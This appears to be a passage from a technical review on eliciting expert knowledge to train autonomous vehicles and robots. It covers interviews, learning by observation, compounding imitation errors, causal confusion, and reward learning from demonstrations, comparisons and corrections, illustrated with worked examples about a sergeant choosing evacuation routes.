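The models represented each player's beliefs, goals and plans, which suited the interviews because people naturally explain themselves in those terms. One player said he listens for the lift because the sound means someone is about to arrive. He also said he sometimes sends the lift up empty to distract an opponent, then runs round another way. Norling could turn this into two plans, and learned that the model had to connect a particular sound with the location of a lift. The answers also raised new questions, such as how the player knew that anyone would be waiting at the top.

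However, the players could not describe how they moved. The game accepts only keystrokes and mouse movements, but the most detailed actions they mentioned were ones like "move to the doorway". Below that level, they continually adjusted their movements to what they saw, without thinking about it. Norling had to build this layer from other sources and advises against relying on experts for this kind of knowledge.

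The players also used the same words to mean different things. Both said they would leave a fight when their health was low, but one meant below about 60 percent and the other below about 25 percent. If Norling had assumed they agreed, at least one model would have been wrong. A designer who interviews two sergeants about "soft" ground could easily make the same mistake, and would have no number like the health score to reveal it.

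### Recording the expert instead

When experts can't describe part of their skill, an alternative is to record them using it. Sidani and Gonzalez (2000), in *A Framework For Learning Implicit Expert Knowledge Through Observation*, argue that most of an expert's knowledge consists of facts, formulas and rules, which are fairly easy to collect by asking questions. They built a system to learn the rest, intuition and judgment, by observing an expert in a simulator without interrupting.

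Gonzalez and colleagues describe an earlier version, in which Sidani combined neural networks with symbolic reasoning to imitate a driver. The system learned about traffic lights and pedestrians in separate lessons. When a pedestrian crossed in front of the car while the light was green, the car stopped, although the system had not been trained on the two together. This is encouraging, but the combination is fairly easy, because a driver should stop if either situation calls for it. Sidani also chose in advance which measurements the networks would receive. Gonzalez and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many tasks, but they expect that a network given every measurement in the simulation would probably be untrainable.

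*Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain*, by van Lent and Laird, describes an earlier project in which Claude Sammut and co-authors used recordings of a pilot to fly a simulated Cessna. They had the pilot fly the same route 30 times and recorded the instruments and controls about 20 times a second. A program then learned decision trees, which are branching series of tests, to predict the position of each control from the instrument readings. This simple form of imitation learning is called behavioral cloning. It failed when the program used all the data at once, because the same reading calls for different actions during takeoff and landing. The researchers therefore divided the flight into seven stages and learned a separate tree for each of the four controls in each stage. The resulting 28 trees worked only for that route and aircraft, but they flew the whole route more smoothly than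 the pilot because they averaged out the pilot's constant small corrections.

van Lent and Laird wanted to learn rules that would apply more widely. Their system, Observo-Soar, runs its current rules alongside the expert. If the expert moves on to a new goal and the system does not, it writes a new rule. As conditions for this rule, it uses whatever features of the situation changed last before the expert switched, on the theory that a recent change probably prompted the switch.

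This worked well for the end of takeoff. The three features that changed just before the expert declared takeoff complete were the correct conditions: the aircraft had reached its assigned heading, altitude and speed. The system did less well when the aircraft had to start its next leg within 3,000 meters of a given position. The range happened to be 2,987 meters at the switch, so the rule required a range of exactly 2,987. After another flight, the system added a second exact number. It could have kept adding numbers indefinitely without generalizing to any range under 3,000 meters, even though the 3,000-meter limit was among its inputs.

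The difference arose because the feature list, which came from the TacAir-Soar project, included a feature for having reached the assigned altitude but none for having reached the position. Observo-Soar could learn the expert's concept only if a person had already supplied it as a feature. Otherwise, it recorded a coincidental condition.

The expert in the experiment was a small version of TacAir-Soar, and it announced each goal, although in principle the expert only has to perform the task. Van Lent and Laird judged eight of the nine learned rules to be reasonable versions of the expert's knowledge. But the experiment couldn't test whether the method captures tacit knowledge, because everything the expert knew was already written down as rules. Van Lent and Laird acknowledge that human experts would also make the learning harder. People react with a delay, or act early because they see what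 is coming, so the last thing to change before they act may not be the cause.

*Hierarchical Procedural Knowledge Learning Through Observation using Inductive Logic Programming* (Könik and Laird, 2002), a later paper in the same line, proposes a system that requires more work from experts. They label each stretch of the recording with the subtask they were carrying out and the object it concerned. Trained on artificial examples from a simplified version of Quake, the system learned that a player who wants an item in another room should go to the door on the shortest path to it. This rule is general enough to work in a new building, but the designers had given the system a map and a way to find shortest paths.

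### Evolving a driver

*Learning Tactical Human Behavior Through Observation Of Human Performance* (Fernlund, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that evolves simulated agents from recordings of a person in a simulator. The paper reports that the agents matched the person well and also coped with new situations. *Evolving Models From Observed Human Performance* (Fernlund, 2004) describes in detail the method and an experiment with five drivers.

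1. The designer lists the contexts, meaning the types of situation that call for different behavior. Fernlund defined five by hand. The most general was city driving. Under it came driving at traffic lights and turning at intersections, and under traffic lights came red lights and green lights. At this stage the contexts were empty.
2. Five randomly chosen students each drove for about 30 minutes in a simulator in Linköping, Sweden. They sat in a real car cabin facing three projection walls. The simulator recorded their speed, position and use of the pedals ten times a second.
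3. Fernlund selected fewer than 300 of the nearly 15,000 samples for each driver, taking similar amounts from each type of situation and adjusting the selection when the results favored one of them. Steering was left out, because all the drivers stayed near the middle of the lane.
4. A computer generated 2,000 random programs for a context. Each took inputs such as speed, distance and the color of the light, and returned a position for the accelerator or brake.
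5. Each program drove a simple simulated car through the recorded situations. It started at the driver's speed and position, and the computer compared it with the driver at intervals of, for example, 0.4 seconds.
6. The computer combined parts of the better programs, made random changes to some of them and kept the best 25 unaltered. It repeated this for 2,000 generations. This is genetic programming.
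7. The process began with the red and green light contexts, then built the more general ones on top of them. Last came the transition rules, which determine when the agent switches to the traffic light or turning context. These had to evolve together, because one context can take over only when the other lets go.

The measure of fidelity in step 5 was an average of three differences between the program and the driver:

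error = (difference in speed + difference in distance + difference in pedal position) ÷ 3

The computer averaged this over the samples in each situation, then over all the situations. If a program was 4 km/h too fast and 2 meters too far forward at some moment, with the pedal in the right place, its error was 2. Adding kilometers per hour to meters is arbitrary, but the speed error shows how well the program is doing at that moment, while the distance error accumulates its earlier mistakes. Fernlund eventually dropped the pedal from the measure, partly because a driver can make many small pedal movements that hardly affect the car.

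Fernlund focused on traffic lights because drivers differed most there. In the first drive, six lights turned from green to yellow when the car was 30 meters away, and the driver had to choose whether to stop. Four months later, the students drove a new route on which six lights changed when the car was 30 to 40 meters away.

| Driver | Lights run in the first drive | Lights run four months later |
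|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| B | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| C | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| D | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| E | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Driver A also ran a sixth light in the first drive, but explained afterward that this was an accident caused by stress, so Fernlund removed it from the data. The recording alone could not have shown that it was a mistake, so even in a study of learning by observation, Fernlund needed the driver's account to decide what the system should imitate.

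The table also suggests a limit on how closely any agent could match its driver. Driver E went from the most aggressive of the five on the first drive to one of the two most cautious on the second. An agent that copied E's first drive perfectly would have matched the second poorly. Some of these changes probably reflect the new route and timing, but part of what the system learned may have been the driver's mood that day.

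Fernlund compared the evolved agents with agents that an engineer and a programmer had built after interviewing the drivers and riding with them, a rare direct test of interviews against recordings. The evolved agents did at least as well and captured some of the drivers' personal habits. But Fernlund defined success as a small difference from the driver's recorded behavior, which favors agents fitted to recordings. The drivers were ordinary students, and the aim was to copy each one "no matter how good or bad". The result shows that recordings can preserve a driving style at least as well as interviews, but provides little evidence about expertise.

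An engineer can read the evolved programs with some effort. One of driver C's rules checks whether the distance is greater than the sine of 73.021637, which is always true beyond one meter. Other parts make more sense than they first appear to. The rule for switching to the turning context checks, among other things, whether the car's speed is less than its distance from the junction. With speed in kilometers per hour and distance in meters, the two are equal when the car is 3.6 seconds away, so the check works as a time threshold even though the program had no measurement of time. C might have been relying on such a cue without knowing it, and an interviewer could now ask about it.

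### Small errors that grow

A system can imitate each recorded action almost perfectly and still fail when it drives by itself. Suppose the sergeant always drives down the middle of a track with a ditch on the right. A vehicle trained on recordings of her driving steers slightly too far right and ends up half a meter from the middle. She never drove there, so the recordings don't show how to get back. The vehicle's next action is partly a guess, and a bad one takes it closer to the ditch, where the recordings help even less.

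Such errors can add up quickly. A vehicle that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps and always recovers at once will take, on average, one wrong step in 100 and two in 200. If its first mistake instead puts it off course for good, so that every later step is also wrong, it will average about 37 wrong steps in 100 and 114 in 200. Real vehicles fall between these extremes. A test that compares single actions with the recordings can't distinguish the two extremes, because both vehicles make mistakes at the same rate while on the expert's path.

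Fernlund was aware of this problem. The fidelity measure let each program drive through a whole situation before moving on to the next, so it penalized programs whose errors built up over several seconds. In the evaluation, the finished agents also drove freely for long periods. The Cessna pilot's recordings may have helped in a different way, because their many small corrections showed the learner how to recover from small errors.

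A more direct remedy is to have the expert watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. Abbott and colleagues built a prototype that works this way, Trainable Automated Forces, at Sandia National Laboratories. The expert demonstrates a task in the simulator, lets the system try it, and demonstrates the right action wherever the system makes a mistake. The new recordings therefore come from the situations the system gets into. In one version, the system found the recorded moment most similar to its current situation and did what the person had done then. If it made a mistake, engineers could find the recording that caused it and replace it almost as easily as they could delete a bad rule.

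The prototype did only simple things, such as following a leader at a learned distance and angle. Handing over control was also harder than the researchers expected. If a person moved a vehicle back onto its path, the simulator could register the move as a sudden burst of speed and send the vehicle flying.

Practice is another remedy, and it doesn't need the expert's time. In *Building High-Performing Human-Like Tactical Agents Through Observation And Experience*, Stein and Gonzalez (2011) first trained agents on observations of a person. These agents were competent and humanlike but somewhat limited. They then practiced the task by themselves, and afterward they performed better and were not significantly less humanlike.

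This result is useful because practice could easily have erased what the agents had learned from the person. During practice, an agent is rewarded for doing the task well, whatever method it uses. If an evacuation vehicle gets points only for speed, it may raise its score by gradually abandoning the sergeant's habit of braking gently with a casualty on board. Designers should therefore measure human likeness separately from performance, as Stein and Gonzalez did. They should also check specific habits, since an agent can remain humanlike overall and still lose an important one.

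### The right action for the wrong reason

Imitation can also go wrong because the learner sees what the expert did but not what prompted it. Suppose a driver always switches on the hazard lights just before braking for an obstacle. If the recording includes the state of the lights, a learner can predict the braking almost perfectly from the lights alone, even on other recordings of the same driver. But when the learner drives the vehicle, nobody switches on the lights, so it doesn't brake.

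In this example, the learner would do better with less information. Abbott and colleagues warn more generally that irrelevant inputs can degrade behavior. If a system has many inputs and few demonstrations, some inputs will match the expert's actions by chance, and the system will learn those patterns. But it can't learn a behavior that depends on an input it doesn't have. Designers therefore have to know roughly which cues matter before the system can learn how the expert uses them.

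Problems can also arise when the system has information that the expert lacks. The simulators that Abbott and colleagues used gave the software everyone's true position, including people behind walls and hills. A human player reacts when someone comes into view. The software may instead link the reaction to that person's position, and then react to someone it shouldn't be able to see.

Observo-Soar's rule about 2,987 meters is obviously based on the wrong cause, but other such errors are harder to spot. Every light that changed during Fernlund's first drive did so when the car was 30 meters away, so an agent might have learned to brake 30 meters before a light when the driver was reacting to the yellow. The two rules produce nearly the same behavior on that route, and the differences show up only when a light changes at some other distance. The second drive included such lights, partly to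 test whether the agents had learned something general. Engineers working from recordings of a sergeant on the job can't set up such tests, and they may have to wait a long time for a case that separates two possible causes, such as a stream beside firm ground.

Asking the expert is sometimes quicker. A driver who says "I brake when it turns yellow" rules out the 30-meter explanation. Engineers can then test the answer by changing one feature of the simulated scene at a time and seeing whether the driver responds.

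### What larger datasets and models have changed

Developers of robots and driving systems now have far more demonstrations than any of these researchers had. This reduces both problems, because a large collection contains more recoveries from mistakes and more cases where the real cue or the accidental one appears without the other. Many models are also first trained on images and text from the internet, so they can distinguish mud from shadow before they are trained on any drives. Some choose a short series of movements at once, which leaves fewer decisions at which an error can occur.

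But both problems remain. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence announced a large model that learned first from demonstrations, then from human corrections and its own practice. On some of the hardest tasks, the corrections and practice more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed in a given time. Abbott and colleagues and Stein and Gonzalez had tried essentially the same remedies on a small scale.

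More data also doesn't help if it is all alike. The sergeant's twenty wet-weather drives could not show whether she was avoiding mud or water, and neither could a million more like them. A large model's general knowledge might make mud the better guess, but it wouldn't confirm that she was avoiding mud. Military and emergency work also involves rare events, for which even a large organization may have only a few recordings.

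### What the designers still supplied by hand

The researchers who learned from recordings wanted to avoid the knowledge-engineering bottleneck, but none of them avoided it completely.

| System | What it learned | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Cessna clones | Positions of four controls | The seven stages of the flight |
| Observo-Soar | When to start and finish each goal | The features of the situation and the names of the current goals |
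| Könik and Laird's system | Which door to go to | The map, the path finder and, in the full design, labels on the recording |
| Fernlund's drivers | Use of the pedals and when to change context | The five contexts, the inputs and the selection of samples |
| Trainable Automated Forces | Distance and angle for following a leader | The inputs, the learning method and which vehicle to follow |

Many of these items are themselves expert knowledge. Someone had to know that flying a circuit in a Cessna consists of seven stages, and the learning failed without this. Fernlund describes the contexts as empty and points out that they restricted only the number of situations an agent could handle. But that restriction is important because the fire commanders' main skill was recognizing what type of situation they were in, and a list of contexts is a list of such types.

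An omission from the list could cause serious errors. Suppose the sergeant drives fast to a casualty and slowly on the way back. An engineer who doesn't think to include "casualty on board", as a context or as an input, will train the vehicle on a mixture of the two. It may then drive at a medium speed in both directions, which she would never do. More recordings of the same kind would only make the vehicle repeat this error more consistently.

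Gonzalez and colleagues proposed automating part of this work with software that finds "interesting" moments in a recording, when the expert seems to change approach, and then works out which context the expert had moved to. *Discovery Of High-Level Behavior From Observation Of Human Performance In A Strategic Game* applies a related method to poker, using a neural network to discover what makes a player switch contexts. This method still depends on templates, prepared beforehand, that identify what the player is doing at a high level.

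Gonzalez and colleagues suggested combining an automated interview with observation. The interview would draw out the mission's goals and constraints and the list of contexts. Observation would supply the knowledge of when to move from one context to another, which they considered the essence of tactical skill and hard to obtain by asking. For an evacuation vehicle, engineers might ask several sergeants which situations they treat differently, then record them driving in each. They could then look for moments when the driving changes but the listed context does not, and ask the sergeants what was different.

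## How much each kind of feedback reveals in theory

Engineers can learn from interviews and recordings which cues matter to an operator, but to train a vehicle they also need to know how much each one matters. The sergeant may want a casualty to reach the aid station quickly and to spend little time in the open, but be unable to say how many minutes of delay she would accept for one minute less of exposure. Engineers can estimate this from the routes she drives, picks or redraws. Computer scientists have worked out how much each kind of feedback can reveal, at least under ideal conditions.

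### Every answer as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. They assume that people are more likely to choose an option if it has a higher reward:

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) ÷ [the sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in S]

- S is the set of options, c is the option the person chooses, and c′ stands for each option in turn.
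- ψ(c), the "grounding", is the robot behavior that an option stands for. If the option is a route, ψ(c) is simply that route.
- r is the reward function, which gives each route a score. The learner is trying to find out what it is.
- β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she makes fewer and fewer mistakes.
- P(c) is the probability that she chooses c, and exp(x) is 2.718 raised to the power x.

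Jeon and colleagues derive this formula by assuming as little as possible about a person whose choices are, on average, within a certain distance of the best option.

Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections all fit the formula. They differ mainly in the set of options.

| Feedback | What the sergeant chooses from |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every route she could have driven |
| Comparison | The two routes an engineer shows her |
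| Correction | Every change she could have made to the vehicle's route |

Corrections also need a rule for turning a change into a whole route. For example, if a person pushes a robot arm aside at one point, the robot can bend the rest of its path smoothly to match. If the sergeant redraws the whole route, her correction amounts to a comparison between her route and the vehicle's.

The formula also covers spoken instructions. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. The learner can infer this because S includes the instructions the person could have given but didn't.

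In a comparison, the engineer knows which options the sergeant saw, but a learner working from a demonstration has to assume what the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can worsen the reward estimate. For example, the fire commander who chose a ladder belt for the highway rescue had not thought of using a rope. A learner that counted the rope among his options would conclude that he thought it was worse than the belt.

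### Three routes and one unknown

Suppose the sergeant judges routes by this cost, where a lower cost means a higher reward (r is minus the cost):

cost = e × exposed minutes + total minutes

Here e is the number of extra minutes she would accept to avoid one minute in the open. The engineers know the formula but not e. She has three routes to choose from.

| Route | Exposed minutes | Total minutes | Cost | Cost if e = 4 |
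|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 2e + 10 | 18 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5e + 6 | 26 |

She drives route A. If she never makes mistakes, A must cost less than B, so 2e + 10 < 20 and e is less than 5. A must also cost less than C, so 2e + 10 < 5e + 6 and e is more than 4/3. This one drive narrows e to between 4/3 and 5.

An engineer then describes a hypothetical route D, with one exposed minute and 13 minutes in total, and she says she would prefer it to A. This means e + 13 < 2e + 10, so e is more than 3. The range is now 3 to 5.

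The engineer needed to ask about D only if the vehicle may come across a route like it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity does no harm if every remaining reward function leads to the same result. Any e between 4/3 and 5 makes A the best of the first three routes, but the vehicle should take a route like D if e is 4 and not if e is 2.

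Real operators make mistakes. If e is 4 and β is 0.5, the formula gives A, B and C relative weights of exp(−9), exp(−10) and exp(−13), so the sergeant would pick A about 72 percent of the time, B 27 percent and C 1 percent. Suppose the engineers initially think e is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 6. A single choice doesn't rule out any of these values, but it does change their probabilities. After she picks A once, the engineers should put the probability of e = 1 at 27 percent, e = 4 at 53 percent and e = 6 at 20 percent.

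### With unlimited questions, comparisons reveal the most

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlimited comparisons narrow down the possible reward functions more than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do.

Comparisons reveal more than demonstrations, as the three routes show. A sergeant who drives the best route shows that she prefers it to the others, but not how she ranks the others. If e is 4 and she is asked to compare B and C, she will say she prefers B, which means that 20 < 5e + 6, so e is more than 2.8. Comparisons among the same three routes therefore narrow e to between 2.8 and 5, whereas no number of perfect demonstrations would raise the lower limit above 4/3.

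The advantage of comparisons over corrections is less useful in practice. A corrected route starts in the same place as the original, while a comparison can involve two trips with different starting points. An engineer could ask the sergeant whether a ten-minute trip from the bridge is better than a twelve-minute trip from the depot, but the sergeant might find the question odd because she never has to make that choice. Emergency stops reveal less because each one gives the learner information only about features along the route the vehicle was following.

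The proofs require that the reward be a weighted sum of features already given to the learner, that the person never make mistakes, and that the engineer be able to ask about any pair of routes. They also require at least one comparison whose answer the other kind of feedback does not already imply. Under these conditions, the result is close to true by definition, because a demonstration or correction is equivalent to a group of comparisons, and the engineer can ask for those and others.

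The same paper also shows that unlimited feedback in one place may not be enough. If every route at a training site had exactly two exposed minutes, the sergeant's choices there would reveal nothing about e. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this and check 200 small, randomly generated maps. Perfect demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards to a very small range on some maps but left a wide range on others.

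They also wrote a program that first picks the most informative maps, then the most informative questions about them. In a simple simulated grid world, it needed about four to seven maps, depending on the kind of feedback, to learn rewards that worked perfectly on maps it had not used. Choosing the same number of questions at random did worse. This suggests that engineers should ask the sergeant about a few well-chosen kinds of terrain rather than hundreds of questions about one valley.

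### With few questions, demonstrations reveal more

Demonstrations reveal more than comparisons at first, which matters because an operator's time is limited. One drive along route A set both an upper and a lower limit on e because it implicitly compared A with every alternative, whereas a single comparison would have set only one limit.

Larian and colleagues measured how much each kind of feedback reveals on one small map with two features, using between one and 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards at every amount. Comparisons came close at 15 to 20 pieces but did not do better. Corrections and emergency stops leveled off much earlier, because further answers mostly repeated information the learner already had.

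Jeon and colleagues ran a similar simulation with three features, in which the learner chose its ten questions one at a time. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Using both gave a more precise result than demonstrations alone, and did so sooner than comparisons alone. The formula makes it easy to combine types of feedback because the learner multiplies the probabilities of the separate answers, treating them as independent once the reward is fixed. *MAVRL* (2026) also learns a single reward function from several types of feedback, including ratings.

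The choice of questions can matter as much as the format. In a second simulated world, which contained lava, Larian and colleagues found that randomly chosen emergency stops worked better than randomly chosen comparisons. People stop a robot when it is about to enter the lava, which gives the learner the information it most needs, but two random routes seldom differ in how much lava they cross.

### How the operator's reliability changes the ranking

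These simulations treated every answer as correct. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) instead varied β, the simulated person's reliability. Demonstrations provided the most information when the person was reliable, but comparisons provided more when the person was unreliable, even though β was the same for both formats.

Their explanation is that an unreliable person who can choose any route will probably choose one of the many mediocre ones, which reveal little about her priorities. A comparison can leave those out and offer two sharply different routes. But the learner has to guess what to ask about, and if the routes differ only in something she doesn't care about, her answer reveals nothing about her priorities.

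An operator may also be more reliable in one format than another. A sergeant who is an excellent driver might steer badly by remote control over a delayed video link, yet have no trouble saying which of two routes is better. The learner therefore needs a separate estimate of β for each format, and Ghosal and colleagues find that underestimating β is safer than overestimating it.

Suppose again that e is 4 and β is 0.5, but that the sergeant mistakenly picks B, as she would 27 percent of the time. Engineers who know her true β and initially thought e was equally likely to be 1, 4 or 6 would now put the probability of e = 6 at 73 percent. If they wrongly assumed that β was 5, they would put it above 99.9 percent, even though e is 4.

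Ghosal and colleagues estimated β for seven people by giving them a known reward function to follow and measuring how often they succeeded. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Estimating β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway.

This kind of calibration would be harder for tacit judgment. An engineer could ask the sergeant to pretend that one exposed minute is as bad as four unexposed ones, then count her mistakes. The engineer wants to know how reliably she recognizes a bad route, but this test would mainly measure her arithmetic.

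A single number such as β also can't represent every kind of error. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were too optimistic about outcomes, estimating β did not help. A sergeant who always underestimates the chance of being seen would make consistent choices, and a learner could mistake her error for a preference.

### A cue the vehicle does not record

So far, the learner has known every factor the sergeant cares about. Now suppose she avoided C because someone had disturbed the soil beside the track, which can be a sign of a buried mine. The vehicle records only exposed and total minutes.

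Her choice of A over C no longer shows that e is more than 4/3, so the lower limit has no support. Perhaps e is only 1, and she would have taken C if the soil had been intact, because C would then have had the lower total, 11 against A's 12. The upper limit of 5 still holds, since it comes from comparing A with B, and neither has disturbed soil.

Asking her more questions about these routes might not reveal the mistake. For example, one sergeant could have an e of 1 and treat disturbed soil as equivalent to five extra minutes, while another has an e of 2 and ignores the soil.

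| Route | Cost to the sergeant who avoids disturbed soil | Cost to the sergeant who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 14 |
| D | 14 | 15 |
| C | 16 | 16 |
| B | 20 | 20 |

Both rank the four routes in the same order. If neither makes mistakes, they will drive the same route, make the same corrections and give the same answer to every comparison. Skalse and colleagues state the general rule that if two reward functions produce the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. The same is true of demonstrations if both functions produce the same behavior. Combining the formats doesn't help here either, because the soil affects all of them.

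A learner that settles on e = 2 will therefore match the first sergeant on these routes and still be wrong about her. If the disturbed soil were on A instead of C, she would take C, because its total for her would be 11 and A's would be 17. The vehicle would still take A, past the disturbed soil.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a similar failure in a simulated robot that learned from comparisons how to feed a person. When the learner could not observe the food, it put too much weight on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, and on irrelevant details such as the angle of a joint. The robot then spilled the food. A robot given the correct reward function learned to feed the person properly even without observing the food, so the learner needed the missing information to infer what people wanted, not to perform the task.

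### Detecting that something is missing

Engineers might discover the problem if the soil varied. On a day when the soil beside C was intact, the sergeant would choose C, and the vehicle would then have two records with the same minutes but different choices.

When the records leave out something an operator knew, ordinary methods may treat her choice as a mistake. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose doctors always give one treatment to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of all patients, and another treatment to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard method will infer that the second treatment is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

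Benac and colleagues instead assume that the experts are nearly always right. Their method first learns the reward that best explains the recorded data, then calculates, for each case, the smallest adjustments to that reward that would make the experts' actions look optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the records are missing something important, and their location shows where it mattered. In a simulated task where a hidden variable determined whether the expert turned left or right, the standard method matched 68 percent of the expert's actions around the turn. The adjustments raised this to 99.6 percent and were concentrated there. The better match is not strong evidence by itself, since each case gets its own adjustments.

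The researchers also applied the method to decisions about treating low blood pressure in intensive care. The adjustments shrank by more than half when the learner received all 14 recorded clinical variables instead of only the time. They did not shrink to zero, perhaps because doctors also relied on what they saw at the bedside. But mistakes by some of the doctors would produce the same result, because the method assumes that doctors rarely make them. The method also can't identify the missing information.

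*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a low estimate of β for every reward the robot can represent as a sign that the robot may be missing a feature. Suppose a person keeps pushing a robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance from the table. Her pushes will look almost random whatever weights the robot gives to the features it has, so its estimates of β will all be low.

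To detect a missing feature, both methods need some behavior that the known features can't explain. If the disturbed soil is always on C, an e of 2 explains every choice, so neither method would detect a problem. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that when the known features explain a person's behavior fairly well, the robot will mistake a missing feature for slight noise.

### Who supplies the list of cues

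A robot can also ask about features it is unsure of. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. If the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time, the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright. Their system detects the variation, tells her it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. This led to better estimates of the reward than asking about features at random.

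The system can ask about the laptop only because distance to the laptop is already on its list of features. Merker and colleagues use a language model to predict which features matter. A current model might well suggest disturbed soil as a feature for an evacuation route, but the vehicle would still need a way to detect it. The model is also less likely to suggest a cue that nobody has written down, such as the weather forecaster's tenth-floor rule for fog.

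*Reward-rational choice* and the proofs about comparisons also take the list of features as given. Once engineers have the right features, they can use the theory to work out which format will narrow the weights fastest for a given number of questions and level of reliability, but they can't use it to discover that they have left out the soil. To find such gaps, they need something like the cue inventories that come out of incident interviews, or an operator who looks at route C and says what is wrong with it.

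*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If the teacher and the learner rely on different features, demonstrations alone generally can't guarantee that the learner will perform well. The paper proposes that the teacher also tell the learner about the relevant features. A sergeant can do this if she knows that the soil made her distrust the track. If she only knows that she doesn't like the look of the track, an engineer would have to find the cue by experiment.

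## Experiments on feedback formats

Reward learning theory ranks feedback formats by how much each answer reveals, but it assumes that the learner has the right features and that people's answers follow a simple formula. Experimenters can test how a system trained on the answers acts. They can also test combinations that the theory hardly covers, such as a driving demonstration together with a record of where the driver looked.

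### Six formats from a simulated annotator

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained reward models on six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. In six of the environments, the learner makes a jointed body run, walk, hop or swim. Another is a robot-arm task, and the other three are driving tasks: merging, highway driving and a roundabout.

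The researchers trained expert agents on each environment's true reward, then recorded agents at different stages of training and cut the recordings into 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps. A program, rather than a person, gave all the feedback by working out what a perfect annotator would have answered.

| Feedback | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Scored a segment from 1 to 10 by its total reward |
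| Comparison | Picked the segment with the higher reward, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | Had the expert agents act from the segment's starting point and kept the best attempt |
| Correction | Paired that attempt with the original segment, if it scored higher |
| Description | Grouped similar moments into 10,000 clusters and gave each its average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Picked the cluster with the higher reward |

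For each format, the researchers fitted a reward model, trained a new agent to maximize the model's score, and evaluated the agent on the true reward. Other formats matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best in one swimming task. Some formats produced agents as good as the experts in three environments, but in other environments agents did much worse than they would have if trained on the true reward.

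The success of descriptions in this experiment is of limited use. A description puts a number on a particular kind of moment, while a comparison only identifies the better of two 50-step stretches, so descriptions supplied more information for the same number of answers. The sergeant would also find descriptions hard to give, because she would have to score a combination of speed, slope and steering angle. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them from people would be difficult.

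The researchers then added random errors to the rewards behind the answers. These errors flipped comparisons mostly when the two segments were nearly equal, and they slightly distorted the demonstrations. Descriptions held up best, with a large drop in only one environment. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true reward. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final agents, especially those trained on corrections, perhaps because the errors kept the model from giving too much weight to pairs that were almost equal. The agents had to run, walk, hop or swim, so the results may not apply to driving.

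A reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. Agents controlling a humanoid body performed nearly as well as the experts even when the learned reward correlated only weakly with the true one, while agents controlling a four-legged body did poorly despite a high correlation. An engineer whose reward model reproduces a sergeant's scores would therefore still have to test the vehicle trained with it.

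Averaging the reward models from all six formats matched the best single format in one running task, but did no better than a typical format in a walking task. In preliminary trials on the running task, every pair of formats that excluded corrections did better than either format alone, while including corrections tended to make a combination worse. Averaging separately trained models is cruder than fitting one reward model to all the answers, but engineers should probably still test each format before adding it.

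### Recording where the driver looks

A recording of the sergeant's driving shows that she braked but not what made her brake. Where she looked is a clue, and recording it takes no extra effort from her. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of people driving in a simulator. It collected 200 drives totaling 71 minutes, with 20 drives on each of ten tasks chosen because a learner could easily pick up the wrong cue.

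The learner is a neural network that predicts the driver's actions from camera images. During training, it minimizes

total error = action error + λ × gaze error

The gaze error measures how far the parts of the image that most activate the network differ from the parts the driver looked at, and λ sets the weight given to this error. The researchers include glances from shortly before and after each moment, because drivers remember what they have just seen and often look at things that are about to matter. The finished system doesn't need an eye tracker.

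Compared with plain imitation of the same drives, adding gaze data raised the driving score by 8.2 percent on familiar routes and 8.5 percent on unfamiliar ones, which had new combinations of weather and lighting. The gains are modest, and some of the improvement could be luck because the researchers trained only one model per method.

Their experiments with 15 Atari games provide better evidence of why gaze helps. Adding gaze data raised scores by an average of 13 percent in the normal games, and by 27 percent when the researchers put the player's previous action on the screen as a false cue. The players had ignored this cue, and training on their gaze data taught the network to ignore it too. In two of the games, the method still worked reasonably well when only a fifth of the recordings included gaze data. *FocusDrive* (2026) similarly adds labels for visual focus to just 13.1 percent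 of the scenes used to train a driving planner.

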